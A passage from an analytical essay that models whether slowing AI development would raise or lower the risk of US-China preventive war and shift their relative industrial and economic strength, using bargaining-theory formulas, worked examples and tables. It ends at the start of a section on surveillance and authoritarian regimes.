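If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole good, worth 1. From next year, the rising state needs to offer only just enough to prevent a war, so the declining state gets what fighting would be worth to it then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × (p2/(1 − d) − c).

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

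p1 − d × p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c(1 − d)).

The left side grows with the size of the fall in a single year, and the right side is a threshold that rises with the cost of war.

Suppose a disputed good is worth 1 a year, a declining state values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before (d = 0.9), and war costs it 1 (c = 1). The good is then worth 10 in total, and war costs a tenth of that. The state fights if its current chance of winning, minus 0.9 times its chance next year, exceeds a threshold of 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. If its chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 in one year, the difference is 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33, so it fights. If its chance will fall by 0.05 a year instead, the difference is never more than 0.6 − 0.495 = 0.105, so it never fights, although it ends up just as weak. The rising state can prevent war in this slower case by conceding 95% of the good in the first year and less in each later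 year. If war costs 30, three times the total value of the good, the threshold is 0.40 and the state does not fight even when it faces the sudden fall.

| Fall in the chance of winning | d | Cost of war | Left side | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.3 in one year | 0.9 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | War |
| 0.10 a year, starting from 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | War |
| 0.05 a year, starting from 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 at most | 0.11 | Peace |
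| 0.05 a year, starting from 0.6 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.053 | War |
| 0.6 to 0.3 in one year | 0.9 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Peace |
| 0.6 to 0.2 in one year | 0.9 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 | War |

The second and third rows show how a joint slowdown could prevent a war. If AI progress would lower one side's chances by 0.10 a year, halving the pace reduces the yearly fall to 0.05, just under the threshold for war. But this result depends on how much the government cares about the future. In the fourth row it cares more, and it goes to war over the same yearly fall of 0.05.

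Part of that difference comes from fixing the cost of war at 1 while the good becomes more valuable. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war destroys a share k of the good itself. Very patient states then fight if the fall in one period is larger than k/(1 − k). If war destroys a tenth of the good, a fall of more than 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

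Slowing a shift in power does not eliminate the risk of war. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A ten-year transition in which AI and trends independent of it favoured the same side could therefore lead to war even if each year's change looked small.

### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that both sides know each other's strength, but Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away how it planned to win. Cyber weapons create the same difficulty today, because a state that proves it can enter a rival's networks helps the rival shut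 it out. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so two rival governments could each expect to win a war.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, not economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the investment is hidden, the rival may strike on inconclusive evidence. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts the rapid growth of West Germany and Japan in the 1980s, which the United States never considered a security threat, with an Iranian nuclear weapon, which would radically change Iran's position. AI is somewhere between these two cases, and investment in it is only partly visible, because satellites can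 detect a large data centre but not what the models inside it can do.

States in the model can also only go to war or accept the shift, whereas real states can sabotage a rival's project. Sabotage that spread a sudden shift over several years could remove the reason for war, though retaliation might start one. The model also leaves out third parties. Allies can make up for some of a declining state's losses, and rivals can end up fighting over a third country.

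The historical record gives the theory some support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the First World War and thinks it usually works together with other causes. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, and that no democracy had ever begun one. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that the theory is hard to test with data because researchers would have to measure what leaders expected as well as how strong their states were.

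The theory does not explain every war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they entered the Second World War. According to Fearon's and Powell's models, they should have waited.

### China and a runaway American lead

The most dangerous shift for China would be an American breakthrough in automated AI research. An American lead of six or seven months could then grow quickly, and China would be the declining state. Its leaders would have a reason for war if they expected to have to accept American terms on Taiwan, trade or their own hold on power, even if they did not expect an American attack.

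Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would lead to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. On this last point they cite a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), who doubt that a preventive attack is likely.

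But Rendall and colleagues don't think these reasons are conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. If that happened, the complacency that now makes war less likely could disappear within months.

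The two sides of this argument partly correspond to different values of c, the cost of war relative to the good in dispute. A nuclear exchange would harm China far more than gaining Taiwan would benefit it. But if Chinese leaders thought they were about to lose their independence permanently, the good in dispute would be much larger, so c would be smaller. China's current chance of winning also matters. With c at 30, a state whose chance of winning is 0.40 or less never fights, however far that chance is about to fall. If China could not expect to stop the American project by force, it would have little reason to try, even in desperation.

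A secure nuclear arsenal also limits how much power a declining state can lose. Fearon points out that preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than give in. Nuclear weapons come close to providing this commitment when a state's survival is at stake, and AI probably cannot neutralize them within a few months. But Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders may believe otherwise and strike first.

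These risks count against racing to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to build it first and then use part of its lead for safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, he seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which they draw on, calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. The commitment problem shows why it could be, since the more decisive the winner's advantage would be, the more reason the losing side has to fight before the winner gains it. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance therefore can't also assume that the rival will wait for that to happen.

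Rendall and colleagues name war as one of three risks of an AI race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. They see little sign that China is racing, but think it might start if Americans keep insisting that it is. They argue that even without an agreement, the United States could reduce the danger by sharing its safety research. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about technology that hinders the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would help prevent accidents and show goodwill. It would do less to solve the commitment problem, because a safe American superintelligence could still give the United States the power China fears.

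### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers, each afraid of being overtaken, deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from a cyberattack on a training run to a strike on a data centre. If the threat worked, neither side would expect a sudden loss of power, so neither would need to start a war to prevent one.

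The proposal has many critics, and Rendall and colleagues cite several of them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, describes how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney conclude that mutual sabotage "probably won't work".

Knowing when to act is difficult because an AI project, unlike a missile launch, approaches dominance gradually, and its owner can hide the last steps. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the threat of attack would deter projects that rivals can observe but encourage them to attack hidden projects on weak evidence. Mueller lists hardening and concealing AI facilities, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance as ways to avert an attack. Each hidden or hardened site makes sabotage less likely to work, which weakens the deterrent.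 Retaliation is an uncertain protection, since the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not know who was responsible.

China is behind, so it has more to gain than the United States from a rule that stops the leader from pulling away. For the United States, accepting the rule would mean accepting a slowdown that Chinese saboteurs could enforce. An agreed slowdown could achieve much the same result with less danger if each side could verify that the other was complying. If they could not, threatened sabotage might still be a useful fallback, but it seems too unreliable to be the main safeguard, because damaging a data centre only delays a project and the developer may keep copies of its models elsewhere.

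### Taiwan

If preventive logic led to a war between the United States and China, Taiwan would be the most likely place for it to start. The island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Taiwan's chip factories make compromise harder through another form of the commitment problem. Fearon describes disputes over territory that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and war followed. Powell shows that the danger comes from concessions that suddenly make one side much stronger, while concessions that each change the balance only slightly need not lead to war. Conceding control over the output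 of Taiwan's factories could cause a sudden jump in Beijing's strength, because it would give Beijing influence over most American AI developers.

China would probably gain little from capturing Taiwan's chip factories, since they depend on machines and parts from the United States, Europe and Japan. But a war or blockade that stopped production would hurt the United States more than China in AI, because Nvidia relies on TSMC while Huawei has Chinese suppliers. A Chinese government that was losing the race for chips could slow the United States this way without attacking American territory.

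An attack on Taiwan would be a poor response to a sudden breakthrough, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working, and their number would give the United States a large advantage for at least a year or two. An attack makes more sense as a response to a long competition in which each side's position depends on its newest chips.

A longer transition has mixed effects on the risk of war over Taiwan. It removes the pressure that a sudden American breakthrough would put on China, but it also gives an interruption of chip supplies more time to affect the AI race. The second effect would shrink as TSMC and others built factories outside Taiwan, which would make the island a less valuable target but might also make Americans less willing to defend it. The Chinese and Taiwanese militaries would both have more years to prepare. Progress in moving chip production is as relevant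 to judging a slowdown as the lead in AI models.

### The United States and a Chinese catch-up

A democratic slowdown would put the United States in the position of the declining state. It has been in that position before and did not start a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring a Soviet Union with a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, he wrote that if this cost continued indefinitely, it could drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorial government, and that Americans might have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

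Eisenhower expected deterrence to work but worried about its endless expense, so his reasoning differs from Fearon's. An AI race without limits could create a similar motive for war today, and an agreement to slow down would weaken that motive.

A preventive war by the United States looks unlikely because it has a much easier response, which is to end the slowdown. Its developers would still have the chips, and the government could order them back to full speed within days. China has no such option against a runaway American lead, because it cannot quickly make the chips it lacks. The yearly shift in power would probably also be small. A year at half pace might shorten the American lead by about three months, and a few months' difference in models seldom decides a war. If that lowered the United States' chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.55, the left side of the condition would be 0.105, below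 the threshold even with c as low as 1.

The exception would be a secret Chinese breakthrough in automated research that the United States discovers too late to catch up. Some in Washington would then call for sabotage or an attack. The finding that no democracy had started a preventive war dates from 1992, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq is at least a partial counterexample, although Iraq was far weaker than China and had no nuclear weapons. Levy also notes that even a limited shift in power can trigger a limited strike.

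Measures short of war can make a rapid shift in power safer. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure of its rival's intentions. In the model, if the declining state adopts limited containment, the rival's cooperation becomes a more reliable sign of its intentions. Chip controls during an AI slowdown could have this effect if they did not look like an attempt to cripple China.

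A slowdown that narrowed China's lag might make an agreement easier by giving the United States more reason to seek one. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) compare AI competition to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner far ahead might as well run, but two runners side by side should prefer to call off the race, since each has a real chance of losing. Goldstein and Salib also warn, however, that merely expecting a rival to leap ahead could cause a war. Near parity does not remove that fear when either side could suddenly pull ahead, so parity is more stable if both move slowly.

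### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. She thinks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, is less dangerous than the uncertain period before it. During that period, states cannot tell what capabilities their rivals have or what they intend, so they assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

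Kreps's argument applies to fast development that rivals can observe through published tests and information about computing power. Much of the benefit seems to come from this openness, which a slow transition could also have. Brundage sees the speed of unrestrained competition as a danger in itself because it already leads companies to cut corners on safety. The editors of the collection in which both write ask whether competitive pressure also makes openness less likely. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, speeding up would avoid fewer years of uncertainty.

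Better information would not solve the commitment problem either. In Fearon's model, the two sides fight even though they agree completely about their relative strength. A Chinese government that knew exactly how far the United States was about to pull ahead might have more reason to act. Kreps's remedy works against wars of miscalculation, which may well be the more likely kind, but it could make a preventive war more tempting.

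However, a longer transition leaves more time for something to go wrong. Suppose that uncertainty about AI creates a 1% chance of war each year. The total risk is about 3% over three years and almost 10% over ten. Slowing the transition from three years to ten would therefore have to cut the yearly risk by about 70% to keep the total the same. Spreading out the shifts in power could achieve part of that reduction, but most of the rest would probably require letting each side see what the other is building. A slowdown without inspections could therefore leave the total risk of war higher than a fast transition would.

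## Economic growth, industry and the adoption of AI

In a long rivalry, economic size tends to matter more than the quality of any one weapon. Prasad and Welch's *AI Race* cites historian Mark Harrison's account of the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan fought better at first but lost to opponents with larger economies and populations. AI could change the relative size of the American and Chinese economies by making firms more productive as they adopt it, letting factories expand without more workers, and setting off growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. The United States is stronger in some of these areas and China in the rest, so the length of the AI transition affects which country gains more.

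### How quickly firms adopt AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their economies, and that it matters less who invented them. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that nearly every industry can use such a technology, so its effect on national power depends on how widely firms adopt it. The opposing theory is that a country overtakes its rivals by dominating the newest industries and collecting their profits while competitors are few. Those profits come early, while the gains Ding describes take decades because firms have to train people and rearrange their work. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s but did not get half of their power from them until about 1920.

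Ding's book applies the theory to past industrial revolutions and, according to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, adds statistical analysis. In the first industrial revolution, France had scientists as good as Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics who could use iron machinery in ordinary trades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, while the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, even though Europe did better science. Ding's last case is Japan, which many people expected to overtake the United States in the 1990s because of its strength in electronics. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding's explanation for why it did not is that American firms used computers across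 the whole workforce and the country had far more software engineers to help them.

The three cases show that a country can lead in a celebrated new industry without overtaking its rivals, but they cannot prove much more than that. The United States in 1900 also had more land, people and coal than Britain, and would probably have overtaken it anyway.

Ding thinks China, like Japan, is weak at spreading new technology. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that assessments of Chinese power give too much weight to new inventions. On the measures he takes from the Global Innovation Index, China ranks about 14th on average for its capacity to innovate but only about 47th for its capacity to spread technology. He also counted 159 universities in the United States with at least one researcher published in a leading AI venue, and 29 in China. He told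 The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

The figures for 2025 support him less clearly. About one American firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services, and nearly twice as many reported using AI when the bureau introduced a broader question late that year. China's industry ministry claims a rate of more than 30%, but only for larger manufacturers, and larger firms in every country adopt new technology sooner than small ones. Estimates of individual use also conflict. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese used generative AI in late 2025, whereas a Chinese government agency counted 515 million users in June, more than a third of the population. Microsoft probably has poor data on Chinese usage, and the Chinese agency has an incentive to report a high number.

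Robots are easier to count, and China installs far more of them than the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Relative to manufacturing output, China installed about five times as many as the United States. China may therefore be slow to spread software but quick to spread machines, which would fit both Ding's evidence and the robot figures.

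The Chinese government also seems to have drawn Ding's conclusion. In August 2025 the State Council launched AI+, a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are weak evidence of what firms will do, because local officials could meet them on paper, but they do show that Beijing wants wide use of adequate models as well as a better frontier model.

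Wide use can make up for an older AI model. Suppose the best model makes a firm 10% more productive, and one seven months older makes it 9% more productive. Average firm productivity would rise by 2.7% in a country where 30% of firms use the older model, and by 2% in a country where 20% use the best one.

Ding's theory may not fit AI if firms need little help to use it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AI that matches human workers to spread much faster than cars or trains did, because it could learn a firm's methods itself, as skilled workers do. If he is right, the American advantage in engineers will matter less as models improve, and the number of AI workers each country can run, which depends on compute, will matter more. Current models still need people to set them up, so Ding's argument applies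 better to the early part of the transition.

As with armies, a joint slowdown helps whichever country adopts AI more slowly, because when AI advances more slowly, each month of lag in adoption leaves that country less far behind. The slower adopter is China if Ding is right, but the United States if China turns out to adopt AI faster.

### Factories, electricity and building speed

According to World Bank figures, China accounted for about 28% of the world's manufacturing output in 2024 and the United States for about 17%. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea together accounted for about 40%. These shares are by value, and they understate China's physical output because Chinese goods are cheaper. For example, China makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States. Its electricity consumption rose by about 5% in 2025, an increase equal to more than a tenth of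 annual US electricity generation.

China also builds faster. Its nuclear reactors usually take five to seven years to build, while the two most recent American ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten. CSET found that chip factories built in the 2010s took about 920 days in the United States and 675 in China. American law and local opposition cause part of this difference, and a government could remove these obstacles if it cared enough.

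China is the dominant supplier of industrial inputs to other countries and depends very little on them for its own, according to an analysis of trade data reproduced in DeLong (2025). The United States is the second-largest supplier and Germany the third. Imported inputs make up a small share on average because large countries make most of what they use, but the average across all industries can be low even when factories cannot do without a few imported parts.

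### Software gains and factory gains

AI can speed up its own development through software or hardware, and the two routes favour different countries. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and chipmaking machines. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories. All three researchers work at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

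The feedback loops take different lengths of time. Training a new model takes about three months. A new chip design takes many months to have much effect, because factories have to make enough of the new chips to matter relative to the existing stock. A new chip factory takes years. Software is therefore likely to speed up first.

| Source of the gains | Delay in each round | Countries favoured |
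|---|---|---|
| Better software | About three months | The United States |
| Software and better chips | Many months | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, better chips and more chip factories | Years | Also China and the Gulf states |

Software gains favour whoever owns the most chips, because they can run the most AI researchers. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and an AI researcher there can use better software the day it is finished. China's factories help with this only by making chips. When better chips also matter, the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines gain influence, and most of those are in countries allied with the United States. When progress needs many more factories, it also needs mines, power stations and construction workers. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might generally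 have an advantage at this stage, because they can issue permits quickly and hold down consumption to pay for investment. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race for industry.

How far software alone can go therefore matters a lot. Davidson and colleagues think there is about a 50% chance that the software loop would keep accelerating without the other two, and about a 90% chance that all three together would, setting aside regulation and conflict. If software is enough, the United States could pull far ahead before China's factories made any difference. If it is not, AI progress would slow until someone built more hardware, giving China time to use its industry.

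### An industrial explosion

Factories today cannot expand much faster than the supply of workers and useful new technology. If robots could do all physical work, including making more robots, that limit would disappear. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this change to begin with AI directing manual workers, using cameras and sensors to watch them and tell them how to do each task better. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, from better individual work (twofold), better-run firms (threefold) and office workers moving to manual jobs (twofold). The estimate is rough, and it assumes that nearly everyone can be brought close to the standard of the best workers in the best firms. This stage would help China, which has more than four times as many workers as the United States and more factories.

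In the next stage, robots would replace the manual workers. The number of robots in the world's factories last doubled in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots that could build robots would double in number in about one year. They expect the growth rate to double after one to five such doublings, because producers learn to make robots more cheaply as they make more.

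Binder arrives at a similar rate by a different method. He uses American data from 2017 on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings each one owns. From these he calculates that a fully automated economy reproducing itself as fast as possible could double its output about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would take well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. These growth estimates are low in one respect, because they assume no new technology.

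The calculation is also of little use for predicting the first few years. Automated factories would start from almost nothing, and Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. The present supply of precision gears would limit production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, though that is about 30 times current production. Output cannot grow much faster than the current trend until new factories open. China, which makes many of these parts, would probably have an early advantage.

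Binder also did not calculate a separate rate for China. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the method, asked how China would compare and noted that the data came only from the mostly rich countries of the OECD. According to the same account, oil resources could not support an economy ten times as large, though a reader replied that companies can already turn natural gas or coal into oil. Binder thinks solar power, batteries and nuclear power could replace fossil fuels, and that output would then double closer to every two years.

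If output doubles every year, a country two years ahead would have four times the production of an otherwise equal rival, as Binder points out. In general, a head start of h months multiplies relative output by 2^(h/12), so seven months multiplies it by 1.5. But China begins with about 1.65 times as much manufacturing as the United States, so the United States would need a head start of nearly nine months to draw level. That is roughly its present lead if one counts unreleased models. After a year of a slowdown by democratic states, the lead might be three and a half months, which would multiply relative output by only 1.22.

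This comparison assumes that a lead in AI models gives an equal head start in automated factories, which favors the United States because American construction takes so long. But it also leaves out US allies. If democracies pooled their industry, they would start with about 1.4 times as much manufacturing as China and would not need a head start.

### When growth rises with size

Economies of different sizes usually keep the same ratio if they grow at the same constant rate. AI might change this, because a larger economy could build more AI workers and robots, and so grow faster than a smaller one. A simple equation for this is

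dY/dt = 0.1 × Y²,

where Y is the size of the economy and t is time in years. The growth rate is then 0.1 × Y, so an economy of size 2 grows at 20% a year and one of size 1 at 10%. An economy that starts at size Y₀ has the size

Y₀ / (1 − 0.1 × Y₀ × t)

after t years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio with equal constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
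| 1 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 1.43 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

By the fifth year the formula makes the larger economy infinite, a sign that it omits limits such as land and energy. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* finds some support for this kind of growth in the distant past, when larger populations had more ideas and those ideas allowed populations to grow. That link weakened in the last century as families in richer countries had fewer children. AI could restore it if output could again be turned into more workers. Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

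In this model, a joint slowdown does not change who ends up ahead. If both economies run at half pace, the ratio still reaches 6, but after eight years instead of four. A slowdown by the larger economy alone has a much greater effect. If only its growth parameter falls from 0.1 to 0.05, both economies grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at 2, so the larger one keeps its lead but does not extend it. If it slowed any further, the smaller one would start to catch up.

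Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same kind of equation and identifies trade as one thing that could stop the larger economy from extending its lead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would grow faster. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies together already have that much.

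The spread of ideas is a stronger objection. The leader has to invent each new technology, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. If both economies benefited equally from everything either invented and built, both would grow at the same rate, 0.1 times their combined size, and the ratio of their sizes would stay at 2. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself, and is most uncertain about how hard that would be.

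One comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research, because no people would know them well enough to leak them. That may be true of research methods, but it is less convincing for products, since a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. History also suggests that copying can be slow when a country lacks the skills and institutions for it. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. China is much better at copying than Mali was, so the American lead would probably not grow like Britain's unless export controls and secrecy worked far better than they have so far.

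It is also unclear whether the American or the Chinese economy is larger. At market exchange rates, China's economy is less than two-thirds the size of America's. Adjusted for prices, it is larger by about a quarter or more. Physical output is the more relevant measure for growth that depends on making robots and power stations, and by that measure China would widen its lead. Anyone who argues against slowing down because growth compounds therefore has to explain why the United States would benefit rather than China.

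### Ageing, debt and ordinary growth

The main trends in the Chinese and American economies partly offset each other. Chinese output officially grew by 5% in 2025 and American output by a little over 2%, a difference that probably will not last. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected in late 2025 that China's growth would fall below 4% by the end of the decade. If the difference did last, China would gain about 6% on the United States in two years, 16% in five and over 50% in fifteen. Measured in dollars, however, China has been losing ground since 2021, because its prices and currency have been weak.

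China's workforce is also shrinking. The United Nations projects that the number of Chinese people aged 15 to 64 will fall by roughly a quarter between 2025 and 2050, with the steepest falls after the early 2030s. The US population in that age group should stay roughly level if immigration continues. Japan, South Korea and much of Europe are losing workers too, so ageing helps the United States relative to China more than it helps the democracies as a group.

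Debt gives neither side a clear advantage. According to the IMF, American government debt is above 120% of yearly output, and Chinese government debt is about as high when it includes what local governments have borrowed through companies they own. China owes most of its debt at home and controls its banks, which makes a sudden crisis less likely but lets bad loans last longer. The United States can borrow in a currency that the rest of the world wants to hold.

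AI could cancel the effect of ageing on output fairly early in the transition. China's working-age population is set to fall by a quarter over 25 years, or a little over 1% a year, so productivity would have to grow about one percentage point a year faster to make up for it. Installing industrial robots at the present rate will not be enough. China installs about 300,000 a year and will lose almost ten million working-age people a year on average, so each new robot would have to do the work of more than 30 people. Software that helped every worker a little could do more. If robots eventually did most physical work, the number of workers would hardly matter for output, although governments would still have to pay for pensions and care.

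Faster growth from automation would make a given debt easier to carry, but Binder expects investors to compete fiercely for machinery and construction workers as the boom begins. Interest rates would probably rise as a result, and governments that have to renew large debts would pay more interest before they collected the extra taxes. In an industrial explosion, with output doubling every year, a difference of three percentage points in annual growth would become irrelevant, but the size of each country's industry at the start would still matter.

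A slower transition gives China's factories more time to expand, but it also exposes the country's economy to more years of population ageing. Factory expansion looks like the larger effect for the next five years or so. After the early 2030s, ageing could outweigh it if AI still cannot replace many workers.

### The contest for other countries' markets

Most countries will buy AI rather than build it, which will give the sellers revenue and some influence. Chinese companies compete mainly through open-weight models, which cost customers nothing beyond the hardware and electricity. Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Singapore's national AI programme now builds one of its models for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's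 Qwen. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere.

These figures overstate China's gain. Downloads bring in no money, and a government that holds a copy of the weights does not depend on China to keep using them. China gains influence later, if the customer also buys Chinese chips, cloud services and updates. China has few chips to spare for export, so for now it can offer many countries a model but not the computers to run it on.

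In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, and American companies have made large agreements in the Gulf. The weakness of this offer is that the US government can withdraw it. Binder mentions that the government temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking ability. A foreign company that had just rebuilt its work around the model would have reason to keep a Chinese one as a backup.

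If AI becomes much more capable, selling it abroad could also change where industry grows. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robot. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would be too. If several American companies competed to sell the service, German firms might even keep most of the profit. The United States would lose from this but democracies as a group would gain, whereas they might not gain from the same sale to a factory in the Gulf.

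A slowdown would affect competition between American and Chinese models in poorer countries more through price and reliability than through capability. Most customers there don't need a frontier model, so a delay of a few months would not change their choice. But Chinese models would become more attractive if a slowdown by democracies limited how much compute American companies could use to serve customers, or if new rules made access less predictable. A slowdown that restricted only the training of new models would not limit exports of existing ones, and might even help them, since chips not used for training could serve customers.

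The risk in a joint slowdown is instead that other countries might not join it. Binder argues that even if the United States and China both gave up automated industry, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing it, because a country that allowed robots would be vastly richer within a few years. But he is writing about a ban on robots after human-level AI exists. Until then, few other countries could take advantage of a pause, because they lack the chips and the models.

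### Transitions of two, five and fifteen years

An industrial explosion could begin around when the AI transition ends, so the length of the transition determines how much industry each side has at that point. Suppose Chinese manufacturing gains 2% a year on American manufacturing until then, and automated output doubles every year afterwards. The table shows the head start in automation that the United States would need to match China's output.

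| Length of the transition | Chinese manufacturing relative to American | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.71 | 9 months |
| 5 years | 1.82 | 10 months |
| 15 years | 2.22 | 14 months |

It is fairly certain that a two-year transition would favour the United States over China. Neither country could build many new factories or power stations in that time, so most of the gains would come from software, which needs the chips that American companies already own. If AI research then accelerated, the American lead could grow well beyond nine months before robots mattered. If research did not accelerate, China could still be ahead in industry a few years later.

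Over five years, the democracies would probably still have the advantage, but mostly as a group, because better chips would start to matter and making them takes companies in several allied countries. Firms would also have had time to adopt AI widely, which would help the United States if Ding is right. But China would have added much more electricity and many more robots, and a serious quarrel among the allies or a loosening of export controls could reverse the democracies' advantage.

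Fifteen years is long enough for China to build its own advanced chips and for nearly every advantage in software to spread. The balance would then depend mostly on industry, where China has the advantage over the United States alone but is close to even with all the democracies together. This judgement is weak because small errors in estimates of yearly growth add up over fifteen years, and because the effects of China's ageing population would by then be severe unless machines had replaced the missing workers.

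The result also depends on who slows down. If both sides moved at half pace, a seven-month lead would become a 14-month one, just enough by this calculation to make up for 15 years of faster Chinese industrial growth. If only the democracies slowed down, the transition would take longer and their lead would shrink, and both changes would weaken the United States relative to China. To avoid that, the United States would have to use the extra years to build power stations and factories, or combine its industry with that of its allies.

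## Surveillance, propaganda and the survival of authoritarian governments

The comparisons so far assume that today's authoritarian governments will still be in power when the AI transition ends. AI could make that more likely, because it helps rulers watch their populations, find opponents early and rely on fewer people to enforce their orders. It can also help them influence voters in other countries. A slowdown would give these governments more years of partial help from AI but would delay anything close to total control.

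### How AI can help a ruler stay in power

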